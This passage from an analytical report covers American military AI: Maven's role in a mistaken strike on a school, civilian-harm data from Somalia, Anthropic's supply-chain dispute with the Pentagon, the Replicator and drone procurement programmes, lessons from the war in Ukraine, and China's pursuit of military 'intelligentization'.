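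Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has a point about the data, because the mistake in the database was older than its contract. An overworked staff without AI might have made the same error. In 1988, for example, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, working without AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

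But Maven probably made the mistake harder to catch. It let the staff work faster, and some of them assumed that a system that combined so much information must also have checked it. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a person made the final decision, and nothing in Bloomberg's account contradicts him. Even so, the officials' description suggests that human approval was a weak safeguard, because someone who has little time and thinks the software has already looked for errors can approve a target without really reviewing it.

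All of this comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not released its findings. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Officials told Bloomberg that the main report had been almost complete for months, but it was still unpublished on 26 November.

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. It still cannot correct the main databases. The changes address the failure at Minab fairly directly, but they may encourage staff to rely even more on Maven to catch their errors. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on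 civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was that nobody would check the results afterwards. Hudson objects that no rule forces the military to pause and submit to an independent audit when a strike goes badly wrong.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

The school is a single case, so it cannot show whether AI makes such errors more or less common. The closest thing to independent statistical evidence comes from Somalia, where American forces began using Maven in December 2017. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, had been recording alleged American strikes there since 2007, and Shabibi used its records to compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures. The last row of the table is calculated from the first two.

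| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Roughly two-thirds of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining third came from strikes killing more civilians on average.

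Maven may have had little to do with either change. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the rules for strikes there. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi concedes that establishing its role across enough cases is "nigh impossible". But the figures undermine the claim that Maven made strikes safer. If it had a large protective effect in Somalia, other changes must have hidden it completely.

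### Suppliers with a say in how the military uses AI

Robert Work hoped to draw on commercial AI as the Second Offset had drawn on commercial electronics. Drew Cukor said in 2017 that working alongside commercial partners was "the only way" to build what the government needed. But an AI company can write conditions into the contract and often updates its product for years after the sale, whereas a chip maker in the 1970s had no influence over a missile once the Army had bought it.

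Google's departure showed that a supplier could leave a project in the middle of a war. Palantir was more willing, and the Pentagon now depends on it heavily. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, Stanley says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Palantir says it will connect any sensor or AI tool the government buys, so the Pentagon can replace individual parts. Replacing the platform itself would be much harder, because more than 100,000 people use it and the older systems are gone.

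The terms of this relationship are also hard to see from outside, since much of Palantir's pricing for military work is reportedly classified. In August 2026 Feinberg signed a one-page memo directing officials to spend up to $243.9 million on Palantir's services by the end of March. He said the company was helping to find delays in munitions production, but he did not name the products or the source of the money. An unnamed official told Vincent that such memos were routine and the Pentagon issued them for other companies too, but declined to give an example.

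Computing power is another constraint. Mazol told the September conference that the Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. He wanted Congress to pay for secure data centres that the government would own and contractors would run.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a more serious dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. It sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026).

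The government argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This argument has some merit. A commander who relies on a model in wartime needs to know that the supplier will not change or withdraw it over objections to the mission, and many people would rather have elected officials than a company decide how the military fights.

Anthropic could reply that it had asked about only two uses, and that a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere without declaring the supplier a danger. But on autonomous weapons, it was asking for more than American policy requires, since the Pentagon's own directive permits them. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

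On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one, and the majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). If it survives, other AI companies that ask for limits on military use will have to consider that the Pentagon may treat them as a security risk too.

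## Autonomous weapons, from demonstrations to mass drones

Maven helps people find targets. The Third Offset also promised vehicles that would travel, work together and fight with much less human help, and by 2016 the Pentagon was testing some of them. Ten years later, American forces have ships and aircraft that steer themselves, and they are ordering small drones by the tens of thousands. They have not shown that they can fight with the large swarms Robert Work described. Most of the autonomy they have demonstrated is in movement, with people still choosing what to attack.

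### Three early demonstrations

DARPA developed Sea Hunter, a 132-foot trimaran, to follow enemy submarines for long periods with nobody aboard. Its builder, Leidos, finished the first sea trials off San Diego in July 2016. According to Shephard Media's *Sea Hunter in new performance trials*, the ship needed "only sparse supervisory control", so people would watch from a distance while it steered. Shephard Media's *DARPA transfers ACTUV prototype to ONR* describes later tests of whether its software could follow the international rules for preventing collisions. The software must detect another vessel, determine which of the two must give way, and change course in time.

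DARPA then handed Sea Hunter to the Navy's research office, and the Navy spent years testing it and other prototypes. In 2026 Sea Hunter sailed itself more than 2,000 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego, and a similar vessel, Seahawk, deployed with an aircraft carrier group, according to a Leidos statement in Ocean News' *Sea Hunter and Seahawk Hit Milestones at RIMPAC*. Gassler, a Navy acquisition official, told the Senate that the technology was mature enough for the Navy to buy vessels in a competitive market instead of paying for more prototypes. In May 2026 the U.S. Navy (2026) picked seven companies' vessels for tests at sea, so it was still choosing which vessels to buy ten years after Sea Hunter's first trials.

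The Perdix test in October 2016 was about coordination among drones. Three F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California. The Engineer gives their wingspan as 30 centimetres and their weight as 290 grams, small enough to launch from flare canisters. William Roper, who ran the Strategic Capabilities Office, said the drones shared "one distributed brain". People set the missions, and the drones divided the work among themselves, kept formation and adjusted when one dropped out.

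Perdix is not among the drones the Pentagon has named in its later programmes for cheap autonomous systems. The test over China Lake used identical drones that were not under fire, and it did not lead quickly to swarms for combat. At Brookings' panel *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), Aditi Kumar, a former deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, said that going from fewer than 30 drones to more than 30 was still a "step change" in complexity, and that getting different types of drone to work together was even harder.

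The pairing of crewed and uncrewed aircraft had a slower start. The drones Work praised in 2015, such as the Army's Gray Eagle, relied on remote human control. The Navy had been planning one of the Pentagon's most ambitious armed drones, which could take off from a carrier to spy and strike. In the middle of the Third Offset, while Ashton Carter was defense secretary, it turned the project into a refuelling tanker, the MQ-25. Hicks and Sherman (2026), in *Move Fast and Scale*, recall watching this from inside the Pentagon. They say the decision may have been right, but that it was generally accepted that the drone had met cultural resistance in the Navy.

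The Air Force has since come much closer to what Work had in mind. In June 2026 it ordered its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside piloted fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* puts the order at 150 or more by the end of the decade and calls the aircraft semi-autonomous. According to FlightGlobal, a program called Hivemind handles tactical tasks on one of the two designs, Anduril's YFQ-44A, including targeting and using air-to-air weapons, while a person gives only limited direction from a distance.

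In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired a missile at a simulated target, and Air Force Materiel Command stressed that people kept oversight of the weapon's release. The software may therefore do most of what a fighter pilot does up to the decision to shoot. Because the target was simulated, the test showed little about how well the software would tell a real enemy aircraft from a friendly one.

### Replicator's two-year deadline

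On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a Pentagon plan to field several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. China had more ships, missiles and troops than the United States could match, and Hicks wanted machines that American companies could build quickly and commanders could accept losing, which the Pentagon calls "attritable". As the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains, large numbers of these machines would spread American firepower across more targets, and China might have to use up expensive missiles shooting them down.

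Hicks also hoped that one fast, visible success would teach the Pentagon to buy other things faster. Her staff first called the idea a "Trojan Horse" and then "The Thing". They asked the services to nominate systems already in development and planned to spend about $1 billion over two years. If the whole sum had bought 5,000 systems, each would have cost $200,000 on average, including software. That is far less than the price of a fighter or a destroyer, but still a lot for a system meant to be expendable.

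By the August 2025 deadline, troops had received hundreds of systems. T.S. Allen, an Army officer who had directed the first phase of Replicator until that summer, told the Brookings audience that thousands more were on contract and still in production. The deliveries included small reconnaissance drones and the Switchblade 600, which circles over an area before diving onto a target. The commander of one Army brigade, which had no modern drones when he took over, told Allen's team that the new ones were among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing.

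Money was one reason for the shortfall. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and passed no new one for 2025, which largely froze spending. Hicks and Sherman say their plan needed no special funding but assumed a normal budget process.

The program also had technical problems that late budgets do not explain. According to Responsible Statecraft, *Wall Street Journal* reporters found that some of the chosen systems were unreliable and that others were too expensive or too slow to build in quantity. A few were little more than concepts when the Pentagon selected them. American industry was also weak in this field. Hicks and Sherman write that the Chinese company DJI had almost complete control of the commercial market for small drones and many of their parts.

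Software turned out to be the hardest part. Kumar said she had thought mainly about how to get more drones when Hicks announced the target, and wished she had turned to software earlier. Without software to direct them together, a commander with a thousand drones of several types would need an operator for each one. The Pentagon had plenty of data for developing such software, but it was scattered across different offices, and Allen's team spent about six months just gathering it. Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) describes the failure to obtain software for large mixed swarms as perhaps the most serious failure.

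Hicks and Sherman count it in Replicator's favour that its aims, methods and funding have survived a change of president. They ran the programme and have an interest in its reputation, but they are right that it changed what the Pentagon buys. Replicator missed its own target by a wide margin. An exact count is impossible because the Pentagon has kept much of the programme secret, and officials declined to give figures when reporters asked after the deadline, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025).

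The secrecy followed Work's old formula of revealing some things to deter and concealing others. Hicks wanted China to know that the drones were coming but not which ones. Within days, Chinese state television aired a segment in which a presenter stood beside a hologram of her. But a rival that later learns that only hundreds of drones arrived may take the next announcement less seriously.

In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within Special Operations Command (The Washington Times, 2025). The group had $225.9 million for 2026. For 2027 the administration asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, but only $1 billion of that was in the regular budget. The rest depended on Congress passing a separate spending bill. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which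 the Pentagon plans to open by October 2027. The last new command of this kind was Space Command in 2019, according to The Express Tribune's *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026).

### The drones American forces buy now

The best-known of the new drones is the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, or LUCAS, which flies into its target and explodes. It costs about $35,000. Kumar said in 2025 that comparable American drones cost $150,000 to $200,000. American forces first used LUCAS in combat on 28 February 2026, the opening day of the war with Iran, according to Defense News (2026). By mid-March the Pentagon was planning to mass-produce it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026).

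Small Wars Journal's *U.S. Deploys One-Way-Attack Drone Force To The Middle East* (2025) calls LUCAS "largely autonomous", which can be misleading. LUCAS is modelled on Iran's Shahed-136, which normally follows a preset route to coordinates entered before launch. A drone used this way needs no pilot in flight, but it would count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. That may change, since the Pentagon has hired Shield AI to put Hivemind on LUCAS as well.

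In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had sent Central Command more than 25,000 autonomous and counter-drone systems that year, for about $782 million. Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) lists about 24,000 systems for defence against enemy drones, some 1,300 one-way attack drones, and about 100 uncrewed boats and submarines. If every attack drone was a LUCAS, they cost about $46 million, or 6 percent of the total cost. Even in wartime, American forces in the region received fewer attack drones in most of a year than Ukraine uses in a day.

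The largest orders are for smaller drones. The Drone Dominance Program holds competitions, called Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly companies' drones and the Pentagon buys from the winners. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the Pentagon ordered about 30,000 drones after the first Gauntlet and plans to order about 60,000 more after the second, with a goal of over 200,000 by 2027. The drones are improving quickly. Only 24 percent of those in the first Gauntlet flew 10 kilometres, while all 11 models tested at long distance in the second flew 15 kilometres.

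Officials have advertised the range, price and American parts of these drones rather than their autonomy. Soldiers flew them in both competitions, and the Pentagon has not said that the drones can pick targets for themselves. The programme could therefore deliver the numbers that Replicator missed without much of the autonomy that the Third Offset promised.

### What the war in Ukraine changed

Work had imagined a modest number of clever machines that would make American forces better than their opponents. The war in Ukraine persuaded many officers that quantity mattered at least as much as sophistication. In 2023, outside estimates put Ukraine's drone use at 10,000 a month. By mid-2026, according to CSIS, it was using hundreds of thousands a month. In February 2026, Ukrainian commanders said strike drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of all hits on Russian targets (Military Times, 2026).

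The typical weapon is a first-person-view drone, which costs about $1,000 and is flown by a pilot watching live video from its camera. Its weak point is the radio link, which a jammer near the target can cut just as the pilot lines up the attack. One remedy is to control the drone through a thin cable trailing behind it, which jammers cannot affect. T.S. Allen said that by August 2025 most of these drones were guided by wire, which he would not have predicted 18 months earlier. But the cable limits the drone's range, and a pilot still has to fly it.

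The other remedy is onboard guidance. It works in roughly these steps:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and marks the target on the video.
2. Software on the drone picks out the marked object in each new frame.
3. If the object drifts from the centre of the picture, the software steers the drone back towards it.
4. When jamming cuts the link, the software carries on alone for the last stretch.

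Allen said a chip good enough to find the weak point on a tank, such as its track, would add about $1,000 to the price of a drone, doubling it. The chip would lower the cost per hit if it more than doubled the hit rate. For example, if jamming and pilot error limit an ordinary drone to one hit in ten attempts, each hit costs $10,000. A chip that raised the rate to four in ten would reduce that to $5,000. It would also save skilled pilots' time. Allen expected chip prices to fall fast enough to make such drones almost certain by 2027.

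Jamming has thus created demand for limited autonomy, in which the machine only finishes an attack on a target the pilot has chosen. This is close to what Work wanted from guided bombs. Allen thought human judgment would matter more as machines took over such tasks, because war produces many situations unlike those in AI's training data, and AI performs poorly in them.

Ukraine has also shown how quickly defenders adapt. Some of its interceptor drones cost as little as $1,000, and in February 2026 they brought down about 70 percent of the Shaheds they attacked. At that price and success rate, destroying one Shahed takes about $1,400 worth of interceptors, not counting the radars and crews. A $35,000 LUCAS drone would fare badly against the same defence. The Pentagon's claim that its cheap drones have tilted the exchange of costs firmly in America's favour therefore holds only while the other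 side lacks cheaper interceptors.

The lesson also fits some American problems better than others. General David Berger, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, told the Brookings audience that Ukraine has one war to survive while American forces must prepare for many, so they should mainly copy the speed at which Ukraine adapts. Ukrainian teams update their software in days or weeks, while the Pentagon typically takes months or years. Distance also matters, because a drone that flies 15 kilometres is useful in a trench war but cannot cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Allen thought large numbers of drones were very good at denying an area to an enemy, but said hardly anyone in the American military sees denial as their main job, since most are trying to win control of the air, land or sea.

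### An advantage that is easy to copy

Cheap drones are a weaker basis for an offset than stealth was. The makers of a stealth aircraft can keep its design and manufacturing methods secret for years, and China needed decades to field one of its own. A small drone consists largely of motors, batteries, cameras and chips that companies sell worldwide. When he announced the new command, Hegseth said that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had spread "low-cost, high-precision strike".

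The United States copied an Iranian design for its LUCAS drones. Central Command described them as "modeled after Iran's Shahed drones", according to Fortune (2026). Iran developed the original despite decades of sanctions and an economy far smaller than that of the United States. American forces had LUCAS in the Middle East by December 2025, about three years after Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukraine.

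When everyone can build much the same drone, the country that can produce the most has the advantage, and that may well be China. Berger recalled concluding years ago that the United States could not outproduce China. Allen said that American suppliers of drone batteries depend on foreign minerals, almost all of which are processed in China and Malaysia. The Second Offset drew on a civilian electronics industry that the Soviet Union lacked, but China leads in the civilian electronics used to build cheap drones.

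Software could give the United States a more lasting advantage, since an enemy who recovers a crashed drone can measure its frame and motors much more easily than reconstruct the program that coordinates a swarm. The Pentagon could also move good software from one cheap airframe to the next as designs change. But it had more difficulty with software than with any other part of Replicator.

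## China's response

Chinese military writers began commenting on the Third Offset within weeks of Chuck Hagel's speech in November 2014, and some doubted that it would work. Wood surveyed their articles in 2016. Hu Xin titled a magazine article "Hope or Fantasy". Wang Peng and Shao Dan, who taught at air force colleges, thought the plan would cost so much that it would need wide support in Washington, and they expected the United States to have trouble keeping a lead because technology now spreads so easily. Robert Work was giving American audiences much the same warning about keeping a lead.

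Others objected to the plan's purpose. In early 2015 Ye Jianjun, a professor at an academy of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), called the plan "Cold War thinking" that would damage international relations. Ye's article appeared in the journal of an institute under the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese intelligence service, so it was probably closer to an official position than ordinary academic comment is.

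By 2016 Chinese engineers were studying the American plans in more technical detail. Three researchers at a state-owned missile company pointed out that Russia regularly jammed the GPS signals Ukrainian forces relied on. They concluded that the Pentagon wanted more intelligent weapons partly to overcome its weakness in electronic warfare. This was a fairly accurate reading of Robert Work's thinking, since he had drawn a similar lesson from Ukraine.

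Chinese officers who expected the Third Offset to waste money still had to prepare for the chance that it would succeed. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study based on Chinese-language sources, found that the PLA feared a "generational gap" opening between its forces and American ones. Iraq had faced such a gap in 1991.

### From informatization to intelligentization

The PLA divides its modernization into three overlapping stages. Mechanization gave it modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, and informatization connects them through computers and networks. Intelligentization means rebuilding the PLA's forces and methods around AI.

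China's leaders were interested in new military technology before the Third Offset. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, written around 2019, Kania cites a state news report from 30 August 2014, 11 weeks before Hagel's announcement, in which Xi Jinping urged the armed forces to follow global trends and innovate.

The government's May 2015 white paper on military strategy described a worldwide trend towards long-range, precise, smart, stealthy and unmanned weapons. It told the PLA to prepare for "informatized local wars" but didn't yet treat AI as the basis of a new kind of war. A few officers were already thinking further ahead. *数字化* ("Digitalization"), another essay by Kania, published in The Strategy Bridge in 2017, cites a 2015 article in which Major General Wang Kebin described China's information revolution as moving from digital equipment to networks and then to intelligentization.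 In January 2016 an article in the PLA's official newspaper announced the dawn of an "intelligentization military revolution". Kania cites it as evidence of how closely Chinese officers were studying the Third Offset.

Two months later AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Kania argues that the match impressed the PLA at the highest levels, because officers thought Go called for the kind of planning that war requires. By early April a leading military journal had published the proceedings of a workshop on what the match meant for command. In August the PLA's Joint Staff Department cited AlphaGo when it urged the armed forces to use AI in their command system. Go suits AI better than war does, however, because both players can see the whole board and neither can block the other's view of it.

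In July 2017 the Chinese government issued a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and build an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion. In Kania's view, AlphaGo had alarmed Beijing about Western superiority, and the Obama administration's first steps towards a national AI strategy increased that alarm. Neither was part of the Third Offset. In October 2017 Xi told the Communist Party's national congress to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization", which made the idea official policy.

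Iida points out in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* that the change is visible in the next defence white paper, from July 2019, in which the government wrote that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon". Even so, in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Bassler and Noon (2021) found that the PLA had adopted neither a definition of intelligentization nor a formal plan for it. Much of what outsiders know about the idea comes from articles by individual officers and academics, who disagree with one another.

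### Command, targeting and swarms

In command, the main question is how much a machine may decide. Yuan Yun and two colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Science proposed an answer in 2019, which Iida summarises:

1. At the tactical level, AI should take command of actions such as air, missile and network defence, where people react too slowly. Humans should step in when the situation is complex or politically sensitive.
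2. At the level of a campaign, AI could take over part of the planning, including the choice of targets and the allocation of resources.
3. At the strategic level, people should keep control of when a war starts and ends and of any weapon that could kill on a large scale.

This is close to Work's position on defence but goes beyond it on attack. Work wanted people to keep the decision to strike, while Yuan and his colleagues observed that authority to select targets and launch attacks at the tactical level was already shifting to AI.

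Work had predicted that authoritarian governments would try to automate war completely because they distrust their own people. Some evidence supports this. Senior Chinese commanders often bypass the chain of command to direct small units themselves, and Kania thinks AI could appeal to them because it would let them rely less on subordinates they don't trust. But she also found many Chinese authors who stress human judgment and want better training for officers who will work with machines. Wang Ronghui of the army's armoured forces academy wrote that humans would remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare". Others expect people to gradually stop taking part in the decisions.

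Central control also has a military drawback. Bassler and Noon suggest that depending on a few headquarters for command gives an enemy very valuable targets, and they advise the United States to learn how to attack them.

The best evidence on targeting comes from requests in which the PLA invited companies to propose AI products. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined such requests in *China’s Military AI Wish List*. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and following targets, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike. The PLA wanted software to combine satellite radar, ordinary images and video, to recognise camouflaged people, and to help a missile distinguish its target from the background. At sea, it wanted to merge reports from many sensors into a reliable track of each ship. This is much the same work as Maven's, but with more emphasis on the ocean.

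Chinese writers have given three reasons for preferring swarms of drones to expensive guided missiles. Each drone is cheap, the attack can succeed even if the enemy shoots many of them down, and a scattered group is hard to hit. Lan Shunzheng, a think-tank researcher, added that swarms could force an opponent to spend heavily on defence, an approach known as cost imposition that American strategists have recommended since the 1970s. The most likely target is an aircraft carrier. An exhibit in China's Military Museum showed a swarm working with piloted aircraft to scout, jam and attack a carrier.

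China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, flew 67 small fixed-wing drones together in a demonstration that Chinese media reported in early November 2016. The Pentagon had tested its 103 Perdix drones only weeks before, so it is unlikely that either test prompted the other. The Chinese company later flew 119 drones and, in May 2018, 200. Kania warns that the number of drones in a swarm is a poor guide to their autonomy. Another Chinese firm set a world record by flying 1,374 drones at once, but such a display can follow a script.

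### Military-civil fusion and what the PLA buys

China intends to supply much of this technology through military-civil fusion, a policy of drawing on civilian companies and universities for defence work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy's origins to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. President Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, seven years before the Third Offset, and Xi made it central to his defence programme. The government has tried to open military contracts to more bidders and to move technology from civilian firms to the armed forces. The internet company Baidu set up a laboratory for command technology with a state-owned defence institute, and Tsinghua University planned a laboratory for military AI.

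Kania writes that Chinese planners closely studied the successes of American defence innovation when they designed the policy. Ashton Carter's Defense Innovation Unit had a similar purpose, although Chinese leaders had been pursuing the idea for decades before he opened the unit.

Three studies of public procurement records show what this has produced. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, carried out the first in 2021, and several of its researchers wrote the later two.

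| | CSET | McFaul and colleagues | Probasco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 343 AI-related contracts | 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards | More than 9,000 AI-related requests |
| Period | 2020 | 2023–2024 | 2023–2024 |
| Money | More than $1.6 billion a year (estimate of all AI spending) | $535.5 million in the 2,090 notices that gave a value | Mostly small budgets |
| Suppliers | 273 | 1,560 | Not applicable |

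CSET estimated everything the PLA spent on AI in a year, while McFaul and colleagues added up only the prices the PLA had published, so the two sums do not mean that spending fell. CSET thought Chinese spending roughly equaled American spending, but also found that AI accounted for only 1.9 percent of the contracts the PLA publicly awarded between April and November 2020.

The published contracts are small, averaging about $256,000 among those with a stated value, roughly the price of seven American LUCAS drones. Many requests gave companies only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues interpret this as a sign of experiments and prototypes, and found no requests for major weapons. The large programmes are presumably classified, so these records are a better guide to the PLA's interests than to its total effort.

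Military-civil fusion seems to have widened the range of suppliers without displacing the old ones. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Almost three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those were founded after 2010. But 11 of the 15 largest winners were state-owned firms or research institutions with defence ties. Many requests for bids required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes the newest start-ups.

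The PLA's AI-related purchases were growing during the period the study covers. It published 1,249 notices of AI-related awards between May and December 2024, a fifth more than in the same months of 2023.

### Copying, countering and taking another path

Some Chinese programmes appear to emulate American ones. The PLA wants decision-support and target-recognition software resembling Maven. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it displayed autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI*. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft have the same role. Chinese analysts have also written at length about Deep Green, a DARPA project of the 2000s that tried to predict the outcome of each of a commander's options.

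The clearest signs of Chinese borrowing from the United States are in vocabulary. Gertz (2026) describes a PLA report on future air war that discusses "mosaic warfare", a term DARPA coined, and "algorithmic warfare", which was in Project Maven's official name. A 2021 CSET study concluded that the PLA regards the United States as both a "strong enemy" and a role model in AI. Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence of borrowing than shared designs, since a Chinese officer may use an American term for something quite different.

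A second group of programmes is meant to disable American networks. CSET found that China was investing more in ways to jam and blind American sensors and communications, which PLA leaders consider especially vulnerable. In 2023 and 2024 the PLA asked for software to interfere with satellite signals and algorithms to work out where satellites are and which way they point.

The PLA paid much attention to American submarines, which are generally quieter than Chinese ones. Software is more likely to pick out a submarine's faint sound if it has data on what the sea normally sounds like, and temperature and salinity affect how sound travels. The PLA therefore asked for water temperature forecasts, salinity maps and records of ordinary ocean noise, as well as algorithms that recognise targets in sonar data. Each of these products also has civilian uses, but together they could threaten one of the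 main American advantages in a war over Taiwan.

These countermeasures follow a strategy older than the Third Offset. *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, a RAND report by Burke, Gunness and colleagues, describes how Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, told the PLA in 1993 to prepare to attack stealth aircraft and cruise missiles and to defend itself against precision strikes. By 2005 Hu Jintao was directing it to master operations against the key points of an advanced enemy's networks. AI gives the PLA new tools for a plan that, like A2/AD, it adopted in response to the Second Offset.

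China is also pursuing capabilities that hardly featured in the Third Offset and that none of Work's five technology areas covered. Chinese theorists want to influence what enemy commanders and civilians think, which they call the cognitive domain. One request was for a library of fake video, images, sound and text in at least ten languages, with tools for putting one person's face on another's body. Others were for software to forecast unrest from news and social media, or to map how opinions spread through online groups. Some of these tools, including portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, would help control people inside China.

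Larry Wortzel, an American analyst quoted by The Washington Times (2025), expects this mixture to continue. He thinks the PLA's emphasis on political control, its dual command system and its limited combat experience will lead it along a "uniquely Chinese path".

### Kania's argument and the older roots

Kania argues in her Hoover Institution essay that China's reaction to the Third Offset "shaped the prioritization of military innovation" under Xi, and that American concepts and initiatives intensified China's efforts. Her evidence is mostly textual. Chinese strategists followed the Third Offset from the beginning, discussed its technologies in military newspapers and journals, and presented their own plans partly as an answer to it. For example, Chinese interest in using AI for electronic warfare reflected concern about similar American work.

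The same essay contains evidence that Chinese military AI had earlier origins. In the late 1980s, China was supporting early AI research through the 863 Plan, a state programme for advanced technology. Japan and the United States had large AI programmes then, so China may have been responding to foreign competition at that point too. Some of the PLA's current projects grew out of that long history of research. Kania also describes intelligentization as an extension of informatization, which the PLA had been pursuing for years.

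These two parts of her account are compatible, because a government can raise the priority of research it is already doing. Her claim is about emphasis and timing, and she does not argue that China would have ignored military AI without Hagel's speech. The articles she cites are good evidence that Chinese officers paid attention to the Third Offset. They are weaker evidence of how it affected China's decisions, because Chinese budgets and leadership discussions are secret and an author who wants money for AI has reason to emphasise the American threat.

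China also influenced American policy. Its missiles and networks had helped prompt the Third Offset, and by 2019, as Kania observes, American worries about Chinese AI were encouraging calls in Washington for a national AI strategy.

### Chinese military AI in 2025 and 2026

China's September 2025 military parade prominently featured uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and underwater drones. The parade shows that China can build these systems and wants other countries to know it, but it cannot show whether they can find targets, work together or keep operating under jamming.

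There is little public evidence about the AI that China's military has in service. By about 2019 the Chinese navy appeared to be using a survey vessel that could navigate by itself, and the PLA may have been using AI to sort satellite data. Probasco and colleagues could not establish whether any of the products the PLA requested in 2023 and 2024 had worked or entered service. One request was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles, which is more than twice the width of the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest. The request shows what the PLA wants for a war there, but the PLA may still be far from having it, since the United States also announced ambitious swarms long before it could field them.

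Chinese experts have expressed serious doubts of their own. Bresnick (2024), in *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, read 130 Chinese articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and found 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of them, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Their concerns included:

- military data that is hard to collect, manage and analyse
- sensors that are not good enough
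- networks that might fail under cyberattack or in heavy fighting
- weak standards and testing
- AI that might hit friendly troops or civilians, or escalate a war

Many of the writers also believed that China was behind the United States. Bresnick counted recommendations for improvement as signs of weakness, which may exaggerate the problems. Censorship has the opposite effect, because criticising the PLA can damage a career. The articles are several years old, and AI has improved greatly since then, although better models do not by themselves fix problems with sensors or radio links.

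Data may be the PLA's most persistent problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* reports complaints in PLA media that data is hard to obtain and interpret. The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it has few recordings of real combat for training AI models. The article also cites analyst Gregory Allen's warning that much Chinese spending on AI goes to firms with better political connections than technical skills.

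The supply of skilled people is another constraint on the PLA, which competes for them with Chinese technology companies and has changed its rules for civilian staff to make hiring easier. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick thought it unclear whether the PLA had the workforce it needed and suspected that its centralised habits would keep it from fully using decision-support software.

American export controls have made advanced chips harder for China to obtain. Probasco and colleagues found requests for processors designed by the American companies NVIDIA and AMD, and for AI models that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had trained on American hardware. Bresnick thought the controls had held back China's AI ambitions to some degree, because its most demanding AI work still depended on foreign chips.

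The shortage probably affects some military uses much more than others. Training a leading general-purpose model takes an enormous data centre, but a program that recognises ships in satellite images can run on far less computing power. The export controls are therefore more likely to slow ambitious decision-support systems than simple target recognition on a drone.
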